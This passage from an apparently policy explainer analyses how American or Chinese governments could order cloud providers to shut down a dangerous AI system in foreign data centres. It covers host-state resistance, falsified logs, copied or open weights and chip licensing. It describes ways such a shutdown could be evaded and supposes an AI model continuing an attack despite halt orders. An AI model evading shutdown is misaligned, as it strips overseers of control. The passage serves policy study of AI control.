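Suppose the United States issues the accelerator order, and the German government immediately orders AWS's staff in Frankfurt to keep every machine running. Headquarters could still carry out most of the American order without the Frankfurt staff. It could suspend accounts, stop virtual servers and withhold the encryption keys that customers' programs need. It could often switch off physical servers too, because most have a small management computer that accepts commands even when the main system is off.

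The local staff would matter more if a machine stopped responding to remote commands. Someone on site would then have to unplug it or turn off the power to its rack, including the backup supply. Staff who obeyed the German order could refuse. They could also disconnect the data center from headquarters, but only before the stop commands arrived.

The US government would also need local help to confirm that the machines were off. It could ask the provider for logs, but a compromised system might produce false ones. American inspectors could not enter the Frankfurt data center without Germany's consent.

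A provider caught between the two orders might halt its machines everywhere except Germany and ask an American judge to excuse it. That would limit the diplomatic damage but could make the shutdown useless. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, as Colgan and colleagues note, so a few machines in the remaining region could be enough to continue the attack.

Courts have also disagreed about whether one country can impose an order on a company's services worldwide. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court ordered Google to remove a company's websites from its search results in every country. A federal court in California then barred enforcement of the order in the United States. In 2019 the EU's highest court declined to require Google to apply Europe's right to be forgotten worldwide. Google can easily vary the search results at issue in those cases by country, but an AI system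 is harder to contain by region because one running in Tokyo could attack a power company in Germany.

If Germany supported the shutdown, it could help in ways that the American headquarters couldn't. Police could enter the building and preserve evidence while local staff disconnected any machine that didn't respond to headquarters' commands. German authorities could also act against servers with no American operator.

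### What an American order would miss

Richardson and colleagues found that domestic companies operate projects accounting for at least 11% of the foreign investment they recorded. They also found more than $10 billion in projects without an identifiable American or Chinese operator in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa. The United States has no American parent company through which to give those operators orders, though it could threaten them with sanctions or ask their governments for help.

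Many organizations also own their AI hardware. A bank might keep accelerators on its own premises, and a criminal group might rent a few from a small company that doesn't vet its customers. A model would be even harder to stop if it had spread to personal computers. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down AI is fairly simple when it runs only in data centers and much more difficult once it has spread beyond them.

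An order to a developer might fail mainly because models can be copied. If someone has stolen a model's weights, the developer can shut down its own service, but the thief's copy will keep working. The same is true of copies of open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways to control AI systems while they are in use. Some commercial technology already exists for most of them, but their effectiveness depends on a cooperative company running the model. None was adequate against a government that ran the model itself and wanted to evade control.

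American chip designers might eventually give Washington another way to reach some of this hardware. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed accelerators in every foreign AI project whose accelerators they could identify. In a 2024 report, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that need a digital license to keep operating, according to Perez. If the manufacturer or a regulator refused to renew the license, the chip would stop working, whoever owned it. This would extend American control to data centers run by foreign companies, so those companies might refuse to buy such chips. Licensing would not affect the millions of accelerators already in use without the feature.

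### China as the home state

The Chinese government could give a similar order to Alibaba or Huawei, whose clouds operate in many countries. For instance, it could direct managers at Alibaba's headquarters in Hangzhou to stop servers in the company's Frankfurt region.

China would face fewer legal obstacles at home. Its National Intelligence Law requires companies to support the state's intelligence work, and its AI rules let regulators suspend some services that refuse to correct violations. These laws do not clearly authorize a worldwide shutdown either. But a Chinese company would be very unlikely to defeat such an order in court, and officials can pressure it in other ways. In November 2020, regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. In April 2021, they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for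 abusing its market power.

A Chinese order would reach much less of the world's computing than an American one. Outside China, data centers run by Chinese companies account for about 1% of the investment in Richardson and colleagues' dataset, though the true figure is probably higher. In eight countries, including Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh, Chinese companies were the only operators to which the researchers could link any investment. A Chinese shutdown could therefore be serious for a country such as Zambia even if its worldwide effect were minor. Host governments could resist it in the same ways as an American one, but they would face the same problems of timing and software.

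China would also have trouble recalling its companies' AI models. Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models, and customers can run them on American clouds or their own hardware. If one of these models had to be stopped everywhere, China could halt the copies on Alibaba's machines, and the United States could try to halt those on AWS, Microsoft and Google. Each government would need the other's help to stop the rest. Heim and colleagues argue that oversight through cloud providers depends on many countries adopting it, because developers could otherwise move their work to a country with looser rules.
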